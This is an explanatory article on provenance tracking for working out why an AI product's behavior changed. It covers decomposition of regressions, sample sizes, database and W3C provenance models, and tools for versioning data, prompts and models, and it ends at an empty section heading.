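# Provenance tracking for finding out why an AI system's behavior changed

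## What has to be explained when an AI system changes its behavior

Provenance tracking for AI systems means recording which version of each part of a system produced each output, and through which steps. One of its main uses is finding which part is responsible when a product that used to answer well starts to answer badly. To do this, engineers compare the current system with an earlier one, so they need a record of what the earlier system consisted of.

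Many parts of an AI product could have caused a change in its behavior, because few products consist of a model alone. A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) defined a compound AI system as one that handles its task with several interacting components, such as repeated model calls, document search and outside tools. They cited a finding by colleagues at the software company Databricks that 60% of businesses' applications with language models used some form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the best passages along with the question. The survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) counts a model joined to a search engine as a compound system,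 but not a model that has only been trained further.

In an invented example, an online shop runs a refund assistant. When a customer asks a question, software searches an index of help articles, and a language model writes the answer, looking up the customer's order if necessary. For months the assistant answers 92% of questions correctly. Then, within one week, the team edits the assistant's instructions, rebuilds the index and upgrades the model, and the rate of correct answers falls to 85%. The share of wrong answers has nearly doubled, from 8% to 15%, and the three changes are the obvious possible causes.

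### What can change

Those three are not the only candidates. Any of the following can alter what the assistant tells a customer:

- The training data, meaning the texts and examples from which a developer makes a model. New data affect the answers only once somebody trains a model on them.
- The weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets. A model upgrade replaces them all.
- The system prompt, the standing instructions that the product places before every conversation.
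- The retrieval index, the searchable store of documents, together with the rules for cutting documents into passages and ranking them.
- The tools, which are programs the model can call, such as the order lookup. Another department can change a tool's data or output format without touching the assistant.
- The sampling settings, which govern how the software picks each token from the probabilities the model computes. At a temperature of zero it always takes the likeliest token, and higher temperatures let in more variety.
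- The serving software, which runs the model on its hardware. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, point out that models compute with coarsely rounded numbers and that the rounding errors add up. The same model can therefore give different answers on different hardware, or when the software processes a request in a different batch, even at temperature zero.
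- The mix of user requests, over which the engineers have little control.

Teams tend to monitor only part of this list. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the model or its provider, the prompt templates, the retrieval ranking or a large part of the documents changes. It doesn't include changes to sampling settings or serving software, though both can change the answers.

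Everything on the list except the users' requests belongs to the system's configuration, the full set of versions and settings in force when it produces an output (training data are included through the model's weights). *Compass* (Gravara, Herrera and Nastic, 2026) defines a configuration as an assignment of values to all adjustable parameters, c = (p₁, p₂, …, pₙ). Even the paper's simple retrieval pipeline has 6 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 480 configurations, from 6 models, 5 settings for how many documents to fetch, 4 programs for reranking them and 4 settings for how many to keep. The paper's software also switches between configurations while the system is running, using faster and less accurate ones when requests pile up. A product like that may use several configurations in one day, so only a record attached to each output would show which one a given customer got.

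### New requests or a new configuration

One answer is weak evidence about behavior, since the same system can answer the same question differently on two tries. A more useful definition treats behavior as a distribution: the probabilities of the possible outcomes, given an input and a configuration. Where outcomes are simply right or wrong, let s(x, c) be the probability that configuration c answers request x correctly, and let P be the mix of requests. The success rate is then

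R(P, c) = the average of s(x, c) over requests x drawn from P.

The rate can fall because P changed or because c did. With 0 for the old week and 1 for the new one, the change splits into two parts:

R(P₁, c₁) − R(P₀, c₀) = [R(P₁, c₀) − R(P₀, c₀)] + [R(P₁, c₁) − R(P₁, c₀)].

The first bracket is the change in behavior that the new requests would have caused under the old configuration. The second is the change that the new configuration causes on the new requests. Economists and health researchers call this split the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar et al., 2026) introduces it with two hospitals, one of which has more deaths, either because its patients are sicker or because its care is worse.

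The trouble is that one could equally well change the configuration first and the requests second, and the answer may come out differently. Suppose, as a variant of the refund example, that customers also started asking harder questions that week, and that the new configuration handles disputes better but fumbles simple requests:

| | Old mix (75% simple, 25% hard) | New mix (50% simple, 50% hard) |
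|---|---|---|
| Old configuration (right on 96% of simple, 80% of hard) | 92% | 88% |
| New configuration (right on 80% of simple, 90% of hard) | 82.5% | 85% |

If we change the requests first, moving along the top row and then down, the new requests lower the score by 4 points and the new configuration lowers it by 3. If we change the configuration first, moving down and then across, the new configuration lowers the score by 9.5 points and the new requests raise it by 2.5. Both calculations are correct, so whether the customers' new requests hurt or helped depends on the order in which we make the changes.

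Such reversals also occur in real data. Quintero and colleagues broke the difference in death rates between men and women into components in 139 subsets of a collection of intensive-care records. The two orders gave opposite signs for at least one component in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a pretrained transformer model. Most of these reversals could have been chance, but 19 of the 76 were significant at the 5% level. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both orders.

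Unlike hospital statisticians, engineers can run this week's requests through the old configuration and last month's requests through the new one, so they can measure all four cells instead of estimating two. This works only if they kept the requests and recorded the old configuration completely enough to restore it. Measuring all four cells shows how large the ambiguity about order is, but does not remove it.

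Some requests may have no counterpart in the earlier period. For example, if the shop starts selling furniture, the old logs will contain no questions about furniture. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) compares the two periods only on inputs common to both, and counts the performance loss on new or rare inputs separately. It also accounts for changes in the right answers. If the shop stops refunding shipping costs, the assistant's old answers about those refunds become wrong, even though neither the assistant nor the questions have changed.

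The grading can change too. Many teams use a second language model to grade the answers, and *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined the effect of upgrading such a grader when its task is to judge whether documents are relevant to a search query. Newer models lost some of their predecessors' ability. For nearly all the model families, the losses were much larger when the grader had to follow a rigid rubric in several steps than when it worked from a simple prompt. If a team upgrades its grader in the same week as its product, a change in scores may come from the grader.

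A behavior regression is a measurable change for the worse on comparable inputs. In the original refund example, the mix of requests, the shop's policies and the grading all stayed the same, so the whole seven-point change came from the configuration.

### What a record can settle

An average can show that something changed, but engineers have to look at individual answers to explain why. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that she has 30 days to return a pair of shoes, when the limit has been 14 days for the past year. Investigators can ask three easily confused questions about that answer.

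They can ask what was in the model's input. The log shows that it contained the system prompt, the order data and ten help articles, two of which still mention 30 days.

Engineers can ask what influenced an output. If a system's answer repeats a phrase from an outdated article, they can delete the article and run the request several more times. If the phrase stops appearing, the article influenced the answer.

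They can also ask what would have to change for the output to differ in the way that matters. The reworded answer still gives the limit as 30 days because the other outdated article is still there. To get the customer a correct answer, they have to remove both articles, or perhaps state the current limit in the prompt.

The record itself shows only what was present. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between items a step *used* and items it *depended on* in its provenance graph, which links the steps of a run to the items they consumed and produced. The software that supplies an item logs that the step used it. A step depended on an item if it would have gone differently without it, and establishing this takes an experiment or an analysis of how information flowed through the run. A step may use ten items and depend on only one. The paper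 makes an exception for steps that ordinary code starts by a fixed rule, such as a retry after an error, because the rule already gives the reason the step occurred.

A model's own explanation is not enough to establish why its behavior changed. Wang and colleagues note that a model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored memory that it never mentions. They also distinguish influence from justification, since a tool's output can change a decision without being a good reason for it.

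Several overlapping terms describe this kind of record-keeping. Provenance is the record of the inputs, steps and configuration that produced an output. Lineage is the part of provenance that links stored artifacts, such as datasets and models, to the artifacts they were derived from. Tracing records the model calls, retrievals, tool calls and messages of a single run in time order. Monitoring measures many runs over time, for instance by the weekly rate of correct answers, to detect changes. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) argues that widely used versioning and monitoring tools can detect that a complex AI pipeline failed but cannot explain why.

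### Detection comes before attribution

If a system's behavior hasn't changed, searching for a cause is wasted effort and will usually turn up a false one. Suppose the refund assistant's true rate was 90% in both weeks. The engineers undo their three changes one at a time and rerun a small test after each. The scores vary by chance, one reversal scores highest, and the team blames a change that did no harm.

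A real decline can just as easily be mistaken for noise. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, complained that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes: a lower default for how much the model reasons, a caching bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep replies short. Because each change affected different users at different times, together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic's staff found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and their evaluations did not reproduce the problems. The instruction to keep replies short had caused a 3% drop, which appeared only in a broader set of tests.

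Chance alone can produce a difference of that size. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at programming tasks by AI agents, which are models that work in a loop, calling tools and reading the results. They ran each of twelve configurations ten times on the same 500 tasks. With nothing changed, the best and worst runs of a configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. These agents solved between about 16% and 64% of the tasks. A system that is right 92% of the time has less room to vary, but a single run is still not enough to establish that a 3-point drop is more than chance. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from the model Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. Either chance or an unannounced change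 in the provider's infrastructure could explain that result.

How many test cases would be enough? Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the usual formula for comparing two proportions p₁ and p₂:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The number 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which accepts a false alarm in one of every twenty comparisons where nothing has changed. The number 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which accepts missing one real change in five. Both are conventions, and a team for which a missed regression is expensive can choose a higher power. For the fall from 92% to 85%,

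n = 7.84 × (0.0736 + 0.1275) / 0.0049 ≈ 322,

so the team needs about 320 test cases for each version. With 100 cases per version it would have only about a one-in-three chance of noticing the drop. A fall from 92% to 89% takes about 1,500 cases per version, nearly five times as many, because the difference enters the formula squared.

The formula assumes that cases are independent, but running 100 questions ten times each does not produce 1,000 independent cases. Naqvi and colleagues give a correction for such clusters. With 20 observations per cluster and a within-cluster correlation of only 0.05, the required number of observations almost doubles.

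A team can often use fewer cases if it gives both versions the same questions and compares the results one by one. Kübler and colleagues base their method on this idea, using a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test uses only the cases where the versions disagree, because cases that both get right or both get wrong don't show which version is better. Suppose that on 322 shared questions the refund assistant went from right to wrong on 27 and from wrong to right on 5. If the new configuration were no worse, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least that lopsided would come up about once in 18,000 tries. In their experiments, Kübler and colleagues could confidently attribute drops as small as 0.3% to real degradation.

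How much sharing questions reduces the number needed depends on how often the versions disagree. If they disagree on 10% of questions, detecting the 7-point drop under the same conventions takes about 160 shared questions, and detecting the 3-point drop takes about 870. Random variation between runs adds disagreements, which makes the reduction smaller. At about 21% disagreement, the rate for two unrelated sets of answers with these scores, sharing questions no longer reduces the number needed.

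An overall average can also hide a severe problem in a small part of the traffic. *CASPER* (2026) takes up an argument by Ma and colleagues that teams should look for regressions in slices, groups of related cases on which a model ought to do uniformly well or uniformly badly. A single failed case is too little evidence of a regression. If the refund assistant's rate on questions about gifts fell from 92% to 50%, the formula would give a sample size of only about 15 such questions per version, though it is a rough guide at numbers that small. But a team that checks 20 slices at the 5% level should expect one false alarm even when nothing has changed, so it needs a stricter threshold for each slice.

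## How a provenance record is structured

After confirming that the refund assistant got worse, a team needs records that connect each bad answer to the documents, settings and steps that produced it. The structure of those records determines which questions the team can answer. Database researchers developed the first precise structures for programs simple enough that one can calculate exactly which inputs produced a result.

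### Provenance in databases

A database query takes rows from one or more tables and produces new rows. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance for the result. Where-provenance gives the locations in the source tables from which the query extracted a piece of data. Why-provenance gives the source data that influenced whether that piece of data appears in the result.

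Suppose the refund shop keeps a table of products and a table of the return limits stated in its help articles:

| Row | Table | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| p | Products | trail shoe, footwear |
| a | Articles | returns guide, footwear, 30 days |
| b | Articles | gift guide, footwear, 30 days |
| c | Articles | current policy, footwear, 14 days |

A query matches each product to the articles for its category and lists the limits they give. The result has two rows, "trail shoe, 30 days" and "trail shoe, 14 days". The where-provenance of the value 30 is the limit field in rows a and b. The why-provenance of the 30-day row is two sets, {p, a} and {p, b}, because the product and either article are enough to produce it. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) calls such a set a witness. A plain list of the contributing rows (p, a and b) would not show that the 30-day row needs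 only one of the two articles.

How-provenance, which Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, introduced, turns the derivation into a formula. Each source row gets a variable. Where the query combines rows, one multiplies their variables, and where several derivations lead to the same result, one adds them. The 14-day row gets the formula p·c, and the 30-day row gets the polynomial

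p·a + p·b = p·(a + b).

Setting a to 0 and the other variables to 1 shows what would happen if the shop deleted the returns guide. The polynomial then equals 1, so the 30-day row stays in the result. If a and b are both 0, it equals 0 and the row disappears. The polynomial also gives the number of copies of the row. If the gift guide is in the table twice, b is 2, and the query produces the 30-day row 1·1 + 1·2 = 3 times.

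Green and colleagues give an example in which two result rows use the same source rows, r and s, but have different polynomials, 2s² + rs and 2r² + rs. The first polynomial represents three derivations, two that use s twice and one that uses r and s together. If r is unreliable, setting it to 0 reduces the first polynomial to 2s² and the second to 0. Only the first result row can therefore still be derived without r, although both rows have the same list of sources. Green and colleagues proved that, for queries that only select, combine and merge rows, one can compute the polynomial once and fill in the values afterwards.

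This algebra has limits even inside databases. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) notes that plain polynomials do not capture aggregation, such as sums, and uses an extended algebra for it. According to *Data Flow Control* (2026), there is no universally accepted version for difference (finding rows that are in one table but not in another), recursion, or calculations over a sliding window of rows. Provenance also depends on how a programmer wrote the query. Cheney and colleagues describe two queries on a travel agency's database that always return the same rows but copy an agency's name from equal columns in different tables, so the name's where-provenance differs.

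### Why a model call has no such formula

If a database query had chosen the limit that the refund assistant gave its customer, the team could see from the polynomial p·(a + b) that it had to remove both outdated articles. A language model that reads the same articles provides no such formula. When the model computes each new token, it can use every token already in its context (the prompt and the answer so far), so any of them may have mattered, at least slightly. It combines them in billions of numerical operations, none of which corresponds to "these two passages together" or "either of these passages".

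A cautious record therefore lists everything in the context, but there is no correct way to turn that list into a polynomial. Multiplying the ten retrieved articles would imply that the answer needed all of them, while adding them would imply that any one would have been enough. To find which combinations of articles produce the answer, engineers would have to remove articles and run the model again. Ten articles have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, and each would need several runs because the output varies.

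### The W3C model

Most provenance records for larger systems are therefore graphs, which are less exact than polynomials but work for any kind of step. The usual vocabulary comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. Its *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three kinds of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a help article. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. It can be a person, an organization or a running program, so the term is broader than "AI agent".

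Four kinds of link do most of the work:

| Link | What it connects | Example from the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| used | an activity to an entity it made use of | a search used the article index |
| wasGeneratedBy | an entity to the activity that produced it | an answer wasGeneratedBy a model call |
| wasInformedBy | an activity to an earlier one whose output it used, without naming that output | an order lookup wasInformedBy the model call that requested it |
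| wasAttributedTo | an entity to the agent responsible for it | a system prompt wasAttributedTo the engineer who wrote it |

Because an entity is defined as having "fixed aspects", a thing that changes can be recorded as more than one entity. In one of W3C's examples, somebody drives a car from Boston to Cambridge. The car in Boston and the car in Cambridge can count as two entities, with the drive as an activity that used the first and generated the second. Likewise, every edit to a help article creates a new entity, which can be linked to the old one as a revision. If the shop's graph had a single node for all versions of its returns guide, nobody could tell from the graph which wording the assistant received. Engineers can name each version by its content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes, which changes whenever the text does.

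PROV also has a link called wasDerivedFrom, for cases where one entity contributed to the making of another. It doesn't follow automatically from the links in the table. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint and generated the picture, but we wouldn't normally say that the picture derives from the paint. Derivation requires actual influence as well as a chain of use and generation, and W3C doesn't specify how to establish that influence. Likewise, if the assistant received an article but ignored it, we wouldn't normally say that its output derives from the article.

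### Adding prompts and model calls

The W3C vocabulary dates from 2013 and has no specific terms for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them for use in scientific computing at two American national laboratories. It treats an AI agent as a special case of PROV's agent, and each tool execution or model call as an activity. The record links each model call to the prompt and model it used, and the model's node holds its name, provider and settings such as temperature. The record also links the call to the response it generated, and a wasAttributedTo link connects that response to the AI agent. If a tool relied on a model's response, a wasInformedBy link connects the tool's execution to the model call.

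The same graph also includes ordinary programs and data files, along with details such as which processor ran each step. This is the main difference from agent frameworks that log prompts and responses separately from everything else. Everything is in one graph, so an engineer can follow a bad number from a sensor through a simulation into a prompt, and then from the model's response into later calculations.

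To capture all this, programmers make two small changes to their code. They put a one-line marker, called a decorator in Python, above each tool's function. Whenever the function runs, the software saves its inputs and outputs. They also wrap the object their program uses to contact the model, and the wrapper saves each prompt and response, along with the model's settings. Flowcept, an open-source system from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, collects these records while the program runs and combines them with records from other sources in one database. The method doesn't depend on a model's own account of what it did. But it covers only the functions and model connections that programmers have marked or wrapped, so any other tool leaves a gap in the graph.

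The first implementation stored only an ID and a name for the AI agent itself. The data model can hold more, including the version-control state of models and tools, which would be most useful for explaining a regression. If the refund assistant used this implementation, the team could see an edit to its system prompt, because the wrapper saves the full text of each prompt. However, a new version of the order lookup would keep its old name in the graph. The team might notice that the lookup's outputs looked different, but would have to learn elsewhere that someone had changed its code.

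Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on a metal 3D printer. As the printer builds a part, sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings for later layers, and another program scores those predictions. An AI agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o then picks a setting. Each decision is an input to the next, so a single mistake can spread through a print that may have thousands of layers.

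The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the team ran its queries on a workflow that mimics the printing process. They traced a decision back to the sensor data and the experiment's setup, retrieved the prompt and response behind a surprising decision at layer 2, and followed a decision's effects forward to the last layer. Users could also ask such questions in plain English in a chat window. The demonstration showed that the graph stays connected across machines and that users can query it in both directions. Souza and colleagues did not measure how often the graph helped people find the true cause of an error, or whether it was faster than using ordinary logs.

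### Two queries on the refund assistant

In the log that tracing software such as OpenTelemetry keeps, one entry often contains a tool call, its arguments and its result together. To turn the log into a graph, one has to split such an entry into an activity (the call) and an entity (the result). For the customer who asked about her shoes, the graph would contain these steps:

| Activity | Used | Generated |
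|---|---|---|
| Index build | 2,000 help articles, including the returns guide (version 3) and the gift guide (version 2) | index 52 |
| Search | the customer's question, index 52 | ten passages |
| First model call | system prompt (version 9), the question, the passages, the model | a request to look up the order |
| Order lookup | the request, the order database | the order record |
| Second model call | everything the first call used, plus the order record | the answer "30 days" |

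A backward query starts from the wrong answer. The answer's wasGeneratedBy link leads to the second model call, and that call's used links lead to the system prompt, the question, the order record, the model and the ten passages. From the passages, the path continues to the search, then to index 52 and its build, and finally to all 2,000 articles. All of them are technically part of the answer's provenance, but that is far too many to be helpful. If the software has also saved a wasDerivedFrom link from each passage to its source article, the query can follow those links to just ten articles. Of those ten, only the returns guide and the gift guide contain "30 days".

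This doesn't yet explain why the assistant got worse, so the team runs the same backward query on an answer to a similar question from before the decline. If index 51 did not contain the two outdated articles, the rebuild is the most likely cause. If the assistant received both articles a month ago and still gave the correct limit, their presence alone can't explain the change, and the team should look at the new model and the edited instructions. In longer runs, engineers also search backward for the step where the error began.

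A forward query starts from a changed article. Suppose the shop corrects its returns guide and wants to know which customers may have received wrong information. The query starts at version 3 of the guide and follows the links to the indexes built from it, the searches that returned one of its passages, the model calls that used those passages, and the resulting answers. If this narrows 50,000 answers to 400, the staff have few enough to check. Many of the 400 will be fine, since the model may have ignored the passage or answered a question about something else.

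The forward query can also miss answers. Suppose the index rebuild accidentally left out the article with the current policy. Some customers would get wrong answers because the article was absent, but the record would have no link from the article to those answers, because the search never returned it. Database researchers have a closely related problem with the set difference operation. A passage is among the top ten only because fewer than ten others scored higher, so its presence depends partly on what the index does not contain. To find this kind of cause, the team has to compare the lists of articles that went into the two indexes.

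### Influence and support

An investigator who finds a link between an article and an answer still needs to know what kind of link it is. Wang and colleagues, in a survey of 71 works on AI agents and their foundations, distinguish two views of the same run. Execution provenance is the full graph of the run's steps and items. Evidence tracing keeps mainly the links about content, which record whether an item supports, contradicts or invalidates a claim and whether one text is a transformed version of another.

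In a small worked example with 20 links, the evidence view keeps seven and drops 13. It also adds four "candidate" links, which mark that content could have flowed from a source to a claim through intermediate steps, although nobody has judged whether the source supports the claim. Many different runs can have the same evidence view, so the view is not enough to reconstruct a run. If a new version of the refund assistant searched three times where the old one searched once, and both ended up with the same articles and answer, only the full graph would show the difference.

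A source supports a claim if the source, taken as true, justifies the claim. A reader judges this by comparing the two texts. Unlike influence, support does not depend on what happened in the run, so the current policy supports the answer "14 days" even if the assistant never received the policy.

An answer can derive from a passage that does not support it. For example, if a passage sets a limit of 14 days in general and 30 days for gifts, a model may misread it and tell every customer that the limit is 30 days.

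Support does not guarantee a correct answer either. The outdated returns guide gives customers 30 days, so it fully supports the assistant's wrong answer, and software that only checks citations against their sources would find no error. To expose the error, the graph needs a link recording that the newer policy invalidates the older claim. Under the survey's definition, the newer source must also be at least as authoritative as the older one, and the outdated item stays in the record, marked as no longer usable.

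### Observed and inferred links

Wang and colleagues recommend labeling each link by how it got into the graph. They call a link instrumented if the running software recorded it, inferred if a person or a model added it afterwards, and declared if the AI agent asserted it, for example by citing a source. A fourth label covers links that a program calculates from the rest of the graph, such as the candidate links. The software can always record what a step used and generated, but it can never directly observe support, because that takes a judgment about meaning.

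An observed link is more reliable than an inferred one, because anyone with the log can check it, but it usually establishes less. The log makes it close to certain that the software placed the gift guide in the prompt, but doesn't show whether the guide made any difference. A link inferred by a model may address that question, but its value depends on how often the model is right. If a model infers links with 90% accuracy and its errors are independent, all five links in a five-link path will be correct only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. An engineer can use such a path to decide what to test first, but shouldn't treat it as a test result.

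Declared links are even weaker, because an AI agent can cite a source that doesn't support its claim. The graph should therefore label the agent's citations and a reviewer's judgments separately, instead of storing both as "support". Reviewers can then count citation errors, where the agent cites a source that the reviewer rejects, and attribution gaps, where the agent leaves out a source that supports the claim.

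One step following another in a log does not show that the two are connected. If the graph has no link between them, Wang and colleagues take this to mean only that nobody has established a connection.

### What granularity buys

Granularity is the size of the units a record tracks. With links between whole runs and whole indexes, the refund team could see that index 52 was in use. Links between steps show which search returned which passages. With links from the individual arguments of a tool call, the team could see whether an order number came from the customer's message or from a help article, which matters if someone might have planted false instructions in the articles. With links from individual claims, it could separate a wrong sentence about the return limit from a correct one about shipping in the same answer. Finer records take more storage and reveal more private information.

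But finer logging does not turn one kind of link into another. A log of every token in the context shows only what the model received, which the saved prompt already shows. Wang and colleagues therefore advise logging at the level of steps for an agent that auditors must be able to examine later. They would spend the remaining budget on the ability to rerun parts of a run and on clear rules for the people or models who judge support.

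Smaller units also make inferred links less reliable, because there are more candidates to judge. Suppose a model flags 90% of the items that influenced an answer and 10% of those that didn't. If two of the ten articles influenced the answer, it will flag on average 1.8 articles correctly and 0.8 wrongly, so about 69% of its flags are right. If the same model judges 100 sentences with the same error rates, and two of them influenced the answer, it will flag on average 1.8 sentences correctly and 9.8 wrongly, so only about 16% of its flags are right. A team that wants links between sentences and claims therefore needs a much more accurate model, or has to confirm the flagged links by experiment.

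### Checking the record itself

Nobody can yet say how accurate complete provenance graphs of AI agents are. Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmark entries and found none that tests the whole chain, from evidence and tool outputs through memory and intermediate claims to the final answer, changes in the outside world and recovery from errors. They define nine kinds of link, and none of the benchmarks supplies correct answers for more than two. Citation benchmarks cover only support links, and benchmarks that follow untrusted data through an agent cover only influence links. None measures whether provenance helps people repair a failed run.

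The catalogue may be incomplete, because Wang and colleagues built it by following citations from 15 works, and no independent second person checked their coding. But the gap would be hard to fill in any case, because one run can have several defensible graphs. Two careful annotators may disagree about whether an article that was present but unnecessary counts as a dependency, so a score against a single "correct" graph would partly measure how far the annotators agree. Wang and colleagues also want separate scores for observed and inferred links, since only the observed ones can be checked against a log.

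Protection against tampering is similarly undeveloped. The survey found no mention of tamper-evident or signed traces in the descriptions of the agent systems it compared. This matters little when the refund team debugs its own product with its own logs. But if the shop and an outside contractor disagree about whose change caused the wrong answers, and the contractor holds the logs, the shop has to trust that nobody has edited them. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to lock in a fingerprint of the graph's nodes, links and their order. An auditor could then detect deleted or rearranged steps without seeing customers' messages. If a model had wrongly inferred that the gift guide caused the answer, the fingerprint would preserve that mistake.

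## Tools that record versions of data, prompts, indexes and models

The refund team's provenance graph refers to index 52, version 9 of the system prompt and version 3 of the returns guide. Those labels help only if each one still leads to the exact content the assistant used. Some tools keep versions of data, prompts and models, while others log what happens in each run. Most cover only one stage of a product's life, so a team has to combine several and connect their records itself.

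### Pinning a version

Pinning a part of a system means recording it so that nobody can later mistake another version for it. Engineers usually do this by recording the part's content hash. The widely used function SHA-256 turns any file into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Two different files could share a hash, but the chance of any accidental match among n files is about n²/2²⁵⁷, or about 4 in 10⁵⁴ for a trillion files.

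Different datasets are more likely to share a fingerprint when fingerprints are short. MLflow, an open-source tool for recording machine-learning work, computes a fingerprint for each dataset. The example in its documentation has eight characters, or 32 bits. Among 10,000 different datasets, the chance that at least two share a fingerprint of that length is about 1.2%.

A hash can show that a file has changed, but nobody can recover the old file from it. The team also needs an immutable snapshot, a saved copy that the storage software doesn't let anyone edit. Any change creates a new snapshot instead.

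Software can use the same method to pin a collection, such as the 2,000 help articles behind an index. It hashes each article, lists the names and hashes in alphabetical order, and hashes the list. If the hashes of two lists differ, engineers can compare the lists line by line to find added, removed or edited articles. This would reveal that an index rebuild had left out the article with the current policy.

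Files with the same hash have the same content, but a hash can change for reasons that don't matter, such as a new timestamp inside the file or the same settings saved in a different order. Software should therefore put settings in a fixed order and leave out timestamps before hashing.

### A manifest for the refund assistant

A manifest is a file that lists the version of every part of a configuration, with a hash wherever one is available. For the assistant's answer about the shoes, it might look like this:

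| Field | Recorded value | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | commit 9f3c…, no unsaved edits | the shop's own program |
| System prompt | version 9, hash 41bd… | the exact wording of the instructions |
| Model | requested "helper-large", received "helper-large-2026-11-03"; hash of weights not available | the model, as far as the provider names it |
| Sampling settings | temperature 0.2, at most 800 tokens | how the software picks tokens |
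| Article index | snapshot 52, hash of article list c07a… | the articles and their versions |
| Indexing rules | passages of 300 tokens, embedding model version 3 | how software prepared the articles for searching |
| Search settings | ten passages, no filters, ranking program 2.1 | how software chose the passages |
| Order lookup | code hash 5e22…, description hash 88f0… | the tool and the description of it that the model received |
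| Serving build | not available | the software and hardware that ran the model |

The software then hashes the manifest and saves that hash with every answer. Thousands of answers can share one manifest, so each needs only a short string to identify its whole configuration. The customer's question, the ten passages and the order record change with each request, so they belong in the trace.

Suppose the manifest from before the decline lists prompt version 8, index snapshot 51 and the previous model, but otherwise matches. The team can then rule out its own code, the search settings and the order lookup's code. It can't rule out the serving build, which may have changed even though both manifests list it as "not available". If the shop ran the model on its own machines, it could fill in this field with the version of the serving software, the type of chip, the number format and the hash of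 the container image (a package containing a program and the libraries it needs). It could also hash the model's weights.

The manifest has to contain the values in use, since a pointer to them may later lead to different values. If a product requests "the latest model", the manifest should contain the name that the provider returned. It also has to reflect any parts that the software reloads while running. A manifest computed only at startup becomes wrong as soon as the assistant loads a new prompt or someone updates the index.

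### Data and training runs

DVC and lakeFS are open-source tools for versioning data. DVC works alongside Git, the system most programmers use to save versions of their code. For each large file or folder, DVC writes a small text file containing the content hash and keeps the data in separate storage under that hash. Git saves the small file, so each commit (a saved version of the code) also identifies the matching data. lakeFS adds commits and branches to the large file stores that companies rent from cloud providers. Each lakeFS commit is a snapshot of a whole repository, and snapshots share unchanged files. Either tool could preserve the shop's help articles, but neither logs which articles each search returned.

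MLflow records a dataset's name, fingerprint and source, which can be a web address or a database table. It can also record details such as the number of rows. If someone later replaces the file at a recorded web address, a new fingerprint may reveal the change, but MLflow can't restore the old file unless the team saved a copy.

Some of these fingerprints can stay the same when the data change. When a team registers only a description of a dataset, MLflow hashes the name, source and column layout, but not the data. For large evaluation datasets, it hashes only a sample of rows from the beginning and the end. If an engineer corrects an answer in the middle of a large test set, the fingerprint can stay the same, so a later change in scores may look like a change in the product. Hashing the full contents of the dataset would prevent this.

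Experiment trackers such as MLflow and its commercial counterpart Weights & Biases save each training run's parameters (such as the learning rate), its measurements over time, and its output files. Their model registries give the resulting models names and version numbers. Weights & Biases can also save datasets and models as versioned artifacts and record which run used or produced each one.

Other tools focus on the links between steps. ML Metadata, a library from Google, stores artifacts, the executions that used or produced them, and the events connecting the two. Its artifacts and executions are similar to the entities and activities of the W3C model. OpenLineage is an open standard for data pipelines. Each message contains a job, a run ID, and the datasets that the job read and wrote. OpenLineage's naming rules help different programs use the same name for a dataset, and the computing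 platform Anyscale uses these rules for its own lineage records. However, a name based on where a dataset is stored doesn't identify its contents. To record a dataset's version, a pipeline has to fill in an optional OpenLineage field.

Tools often record lineage automatically only within the vendor's own platform. In *ML Lineage*, from the data company Snowflake, the software itself links a dataset to a model if a team trains the model with Snowflake's own library and data format. A team that trains elsewhere can add the link by passing in a table from the source data when it registers the model, but the link is then reliable only if the team chose the right table.

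Two research tools produce graphs in W3C's PROV format. MLflow2PROV combines the records of MLflow experiments with the history of the code in Git. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes yProv4ML, which collects its records during training. It divides a run into stages such as training and validation, and divides training into epochs (passes through the data). For each stage it saves files, settings and measurements, including energy use. It treats every item as an output unless a programmer marks it as an input, so if the programmer forgets to mark the training data, the graph will show the dataset as something the run produced.

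Padovani and colleagues used yProv4ML while training models on satellite images with the Frontier supercomputer. They compared two model designs, each in four sizes and with five processor counts. Their results concern the trade-off between energy use and performance, so they don't show whether the provenance graph would help explain a change in a model's behavior. Rerunning a training experiment from the provenance file alone was still a goal for later versions of yProv4ML.

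### Prompts and application versions

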